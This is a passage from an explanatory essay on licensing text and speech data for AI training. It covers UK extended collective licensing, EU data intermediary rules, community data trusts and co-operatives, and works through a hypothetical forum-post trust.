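More than 250 British publishers had joined the collective licensing scheme, according to Books+Publishing's *More than 250 UK publishers opt in to collective AI licensing scheme*. It is less clear whether any developer has bought the licence. Tobitt's *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the agency was only in early talks with AI companies. Publishers' Licensing Services' *IPG Autumn Conference 2026* (2026) still called collective licensing "a possible route" for publishers.

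Tom West, who runs Publishers' Licensing Services, gave Tobitt three reasons why large developers might buy it: websites are increasingly blocking crawlers, lawsuits make unlicensed copying risky, and models need human writing. The first is the most convincing, because the store can offer text that crawlers cannot reach. The legal risk depends on where a developer trains its models, and the need for human writing does not give developers a reason to pay for any particular publisher's books.

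Developers may pay more readily for retrieval than for training. In November 2026, Yahoo became the first licensee of another collective scheme, according to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026). The scheme's payments depend on how an AI product uses a publisher's content and whether it credits the publisher.

In a survey by the British authors' society, about 81% of respondents said they would welcome a collective licence, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*. But a voluntary licence, like a forum trust, covers only people who know about it and join. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* argues that the resulting gaps deny developers the legal certainty they want, and that small creators are the least likely to join.

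### Licensing authors who never joined

Extended collective licensing lets a collecting society also license the works of non-members who have not opted out. Nordic countries began using it in the 1960s so that broadcasters could use music and writing without finding every author. Britain adopted a version in the *Copyright and Rights in Performances (Extended Collective Licensing) Regulations 2014*.

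1. A society that already licenses a certain type of work applies to the government. It must represent a significant share of the right holders for that type of work. A substantial proportion of the members who vote must also have given informed consent.
2. The government publishes the application and allows at least 28 days for comments. It must be satisfied with the arrangements for opting out, publicising the scheme and paying non-members. The first authorisation lasts up to five years and specifies the types of work and the permitted uses.
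3. A non-member can opt out before or after the scheme starts, for some or all of her works. The society must confirm this within 14 days and tell its licensees. Existing licences for those works must end within six months, or nine for some educational users.
4. The society sells non-exclusive licences. The law treats each one as if the copyright owner had granted it, so a licensee who follows its terms does not infringe.
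5. The society deducts a reasonable administration fee and pays the non-members it has found, within nine months of the end of the financial year. It puts the rest in a separate account and publishes information about works whose owners are missing.
6. After three years, unclaimed money normally goes to the government. Eight years after the authorisation, the government can decide how to use it, for example on cultural or educational activities that benefit non-members.

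A non-member who thinks her payment is too low can send the society evidence of the usual fee or of how much licensees used her work. The society must keep a public list of people who have opted out. If the government revokes the authorisation, every licence under the scheme lapses.

A trust deed alone cannot give trustees the power to license non-members' work. The UK Government said that no authorised extended licensing scheme was operating in Britain in March 2026, but that extended licensing might be useful if collecting societies established a collective licence for AI training.

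### Extended licences for AI

Spain was the first EU country to attempt extended licensing for generative AI. It published a draft decree in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later after authors' organisations objected, according to Wolters Kluwer. The draft would have given developers ten working days to stop using a work after its author opted out, but it did not specify how this applied to a model already trained on the work.

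EU law lets member states create such collective licensing schemes where asking every owner individually would be too difficult, as it is for web text. But each scheme covers copying in only one country. It also cannot override the EU's text and data mining exception, so an author who doesn't want her work used for training may have to opt out twice, first by reserving her rights under the exception and then by opting out of the collective licence that would otherwise apply to those reserved rights.

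Developers may also find the licence too narrow. If it covers only copying for training, a developer could still face a claim when its model reproduces a work. A licence that covers the model's output would interfere much more with authors' control over their work, and a developer that already has a contract with an author might have to pay twice.

According to the UK Government, India consulted in late 2025 on a compulsory licence that would let developers train on any content they had accessed lawfully. A committee would set the payment, due once the developer had commercialised the model. Australia was considering whether to create a new framework for collective licensing or keep licensing voluntary.

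The British safeguards suit photocopying better than training. A school can stop copying a chapter within six months of an author's opt-out, but a trained model is much harder to change. An AI scheme, like a default national trust, would therefore need a waiting period before the first licence. It should also let people refuse either training or retrieval while allowing the other.

### The forum thread under an extended licence

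No British collecting society collects fees for forum posts, so the forum trust would have to make its own application. It may qualify, because the 2014 Regulations accept non-profit bodies that manage copyrights for several owners under an assignment. The three trustees would probably have to form a company first.

Suppose 80,000 people have written on the forum, including the trust's 50,000 members. The trustees could reasonably claim significant representation for a scheme covering only this forum, but almost certainly not for one covering every forum post in Britain. They would also need their members' consent, and some of the 20,000 members who oppose commercial use would probably vote against the scheme.

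Suppose the government approves the scheme for training and that, of the thread's 12 contributors, only Priya, Tom and Grace are members.

| Who | What the extended licence would do |
|---|---|
| Priya | Nothing new, because the trustees already hold her copyright |
| Owen, who wrote a post with Grace | Let the trustees license the joint post unless he opts out |
| Tom's employer | Cover the two posts Tom wrote at work unless the employer opts out |
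| boilerdave47 | Cover his posts, with his fee set aside in case he returns |
| The newspaper | Perhaps cover the quoted article, because the Regulations include works embedded in other works; the newspaper could opt out |
| The nurse | Nothing, because she has no copyright and keeps her data protection rights |
| The platform | Leave its own licence in place, but give it no power to opt out for its members |

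The trustees could previously license at most 800 of the thread's 4,000 tokens. With an extended licence, they could offer nearly all the wording that copyright protects, including the post by Grace and Owen.

If developers' payments rose in proportion to the number of writers, from £150,000 to £240,000 a year, each writer would still get £3 before costs. If the trustees found half of the 30,000 non-members, they would pay them £45,000 and put the other half's £45,000 in the separate account. The platform has everyone's email address and could forward a notice, but it might refuse because the trust would compete with the platform's own sales to developers.

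Opting out would protect Owen only from future copying. The developer would have copied his post lawfully before the licence ended, and under the High Court's decision in *Getty* it could keep the model if the model did not contain his post. The scheme also would not help him against a developer that trained in Singapore, or one that had bought the posts from the platform.

### Guardians, libraries and co-operatives

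Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, uses a licence based on guardianship, the *Kaitiakitanga License*. In a ten-day campaign in 2018, about 2,500 people recorded themselves reading Māori phrases, producing more than 300 hours of labelled speech, which Te Hiku used to build speech recognition software. Under the licence, Te Hiku acts as *kaitiaki*, or guardian, of data that people share through its Rongo app, and may use it to improve its models only in keeping with Māori values and the revival of the language. Te Hiku says the terms for its Kaituhi tool forbid using the tool to build Māori datasets or language models.

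The guardian has a duty similar to a trustee's, owed to a whole community rather than only to the people who made recordings. But the licence is not an English trust, and Te Hiku calls it a work in progress. It is strongest over recordings that Te Hiku keeps to itself, and it cannot stop a developer from collecting Māori speech elsewhere. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech model on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including more than 1,000 hours it classed as Māori.

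The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, has collected speech since 2017 through its Common Voice project. Volunteers have recorded more than 30,000 hours in over 100 languages, and Mozilla waives copyright in the dataset so that anyone can use it. In 2025 Mozilla launched the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform on which communities can publish datasets, set their own terms and decide whether to charge. A community that chooses a restrictive licence can turn down a developer, an option Common Voice's volunteers gave up when they donated their recordings.

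Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative avoids most copyright problems by using old books. It began in December 2024 with money from Microsoft and OpenAI, and in June 2025 it released 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard's library. They contain about 242 billion tokens, roughly 120 times as many as the forum trust's posts. Nobody owned copyright in the books, but Harvard controlled the scans, so it could restrict commercial use in the terms of the first release. A developer with its own scans of the same books would not need Harvard's permission.

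Co-operatives give the people who supply data a vote. The closest example for text is READ-COOP, a European co-operative founded in 2019 that runs Transkribus, software for reading old handwriting. Its members include archives, universities and individuals, and it trains models on pages that users have transcribed. Members have a reason to join because better models save them work. By contrast, someone who posts on a forum would get a vote from joining a co-operative but very little money.

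### Data intermediaries in the EU

The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, regulates services that connect people or organisations holding data with those that want to use it. A provider must notify a national authority and run the service through a separate legal entity, and it may not use the data for its own purposes. If it helps individuals exercise their data protection rights, it must act in their best interests. The Act also recognises data co-operatives, which help members negotiate terms for the use of their data.

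These rules address Delacroix and Lawrence's worry about companies that profit from the data they look after. But the Act excludes services that focus on copyright content. An intermediary could help the nurse ask for her name to be erased, but a body that mainly licensed Priya's posts would not be covered.

The Act also has a voluntary register for data altruism organisations, which are non-profits that collect data people give without payment for purposes such as medical research. Such an organisation could collect recordings or messages for a public language model, with the speakers' consent. Only a few organisations have registered.

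In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to repeal the Act and move a shorter version of its rules into another law, the Data Act. Registration would become voluntary for intermediaries too, and they could keep the service separate within one company instead of creating a second company. Data altruism organisations would have fewer reporting duties. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the changes, and the original rules apply until a reform becomes law. Lower costs might attract more intermediaries, but contributors would have less protection from an intermediary that also sold other services to developers. None of these rules apply in Britain.

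### The legal forms compared

A contributor choosing between these bodies would want to know whom the managers must serve and what she could do if they failed her.

| Form | Loyalty owed | Who can sue the managers | Reach over non-members | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | To the beneficiaries | Any beneficiary | None | High: records, insurance and legal advice |
| Company | Directors owe it to the company | The company; a member with a court's permission | None | Low to set up |
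| Co-operative | Directors owe it to the co-operative | The co-operative; a member only in limited cases | None | Moderate, because members need meetings and votes |
| Collecting society | By regulation, to right holders as a group | Usually the society; members can enforce their contracts | None, unless authorised to grant extended licences | Low for each member if the society already exists |
| EU intermediary | To individuals whose rights it helps them use | Users under their contracts; a regulator can also act | None | Moderate, and lower if the 2025 proposal passes |

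The differences in loyalty are smaller in practice than they appear in the table. In 2016 the writer Martin Vogel won a case in Germany's highest civil court against VG Wort, a collecting society for writers and publishers. The court ruled that the society could not give publishers a fixed share of the money due to authors, even though most of its members had accepted the arrangement. It treated the society as holding that money on behalf of the people whose rights had earned it. German law has no equivalent of the English trust, but Vogel got much the same protection as a trust would have given him.

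A collecting society can also face a limit on its prices. In Britain, a developer that thinks a society's licence is unreasonable can take the dispute to the Copyright Tribunal, a specialist judicial body. A trust that licensed thousands of authors' posts would probably face the same control, so its trustees could not charge whatever they liked.

Using an existing society would be cheaper than setting up the forum trust, because the society already has records, staff and customers, which the trust would have to pay for out of its licence fees. VG Wort even pays for some writing on the web, if the author places an invisible counter in the page and enough people read it. But the text usually has to be at least 1,800 characters long, about twice the length of one of Priya's posts, and an ordinary forum member cannot add a counter to the platform's pages.

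Contributors can also combine these forms. A co-operative could hold its members' copyrights on trust, so that members could elect the board and also sue if the co-operative misused their rights. If it was non-profit and represented enough writers, it could also apply to grant extended licences. It would then have to comply with trust law, co-operative law and the rules for collecting societies, which would be expensive for a body with so little income.
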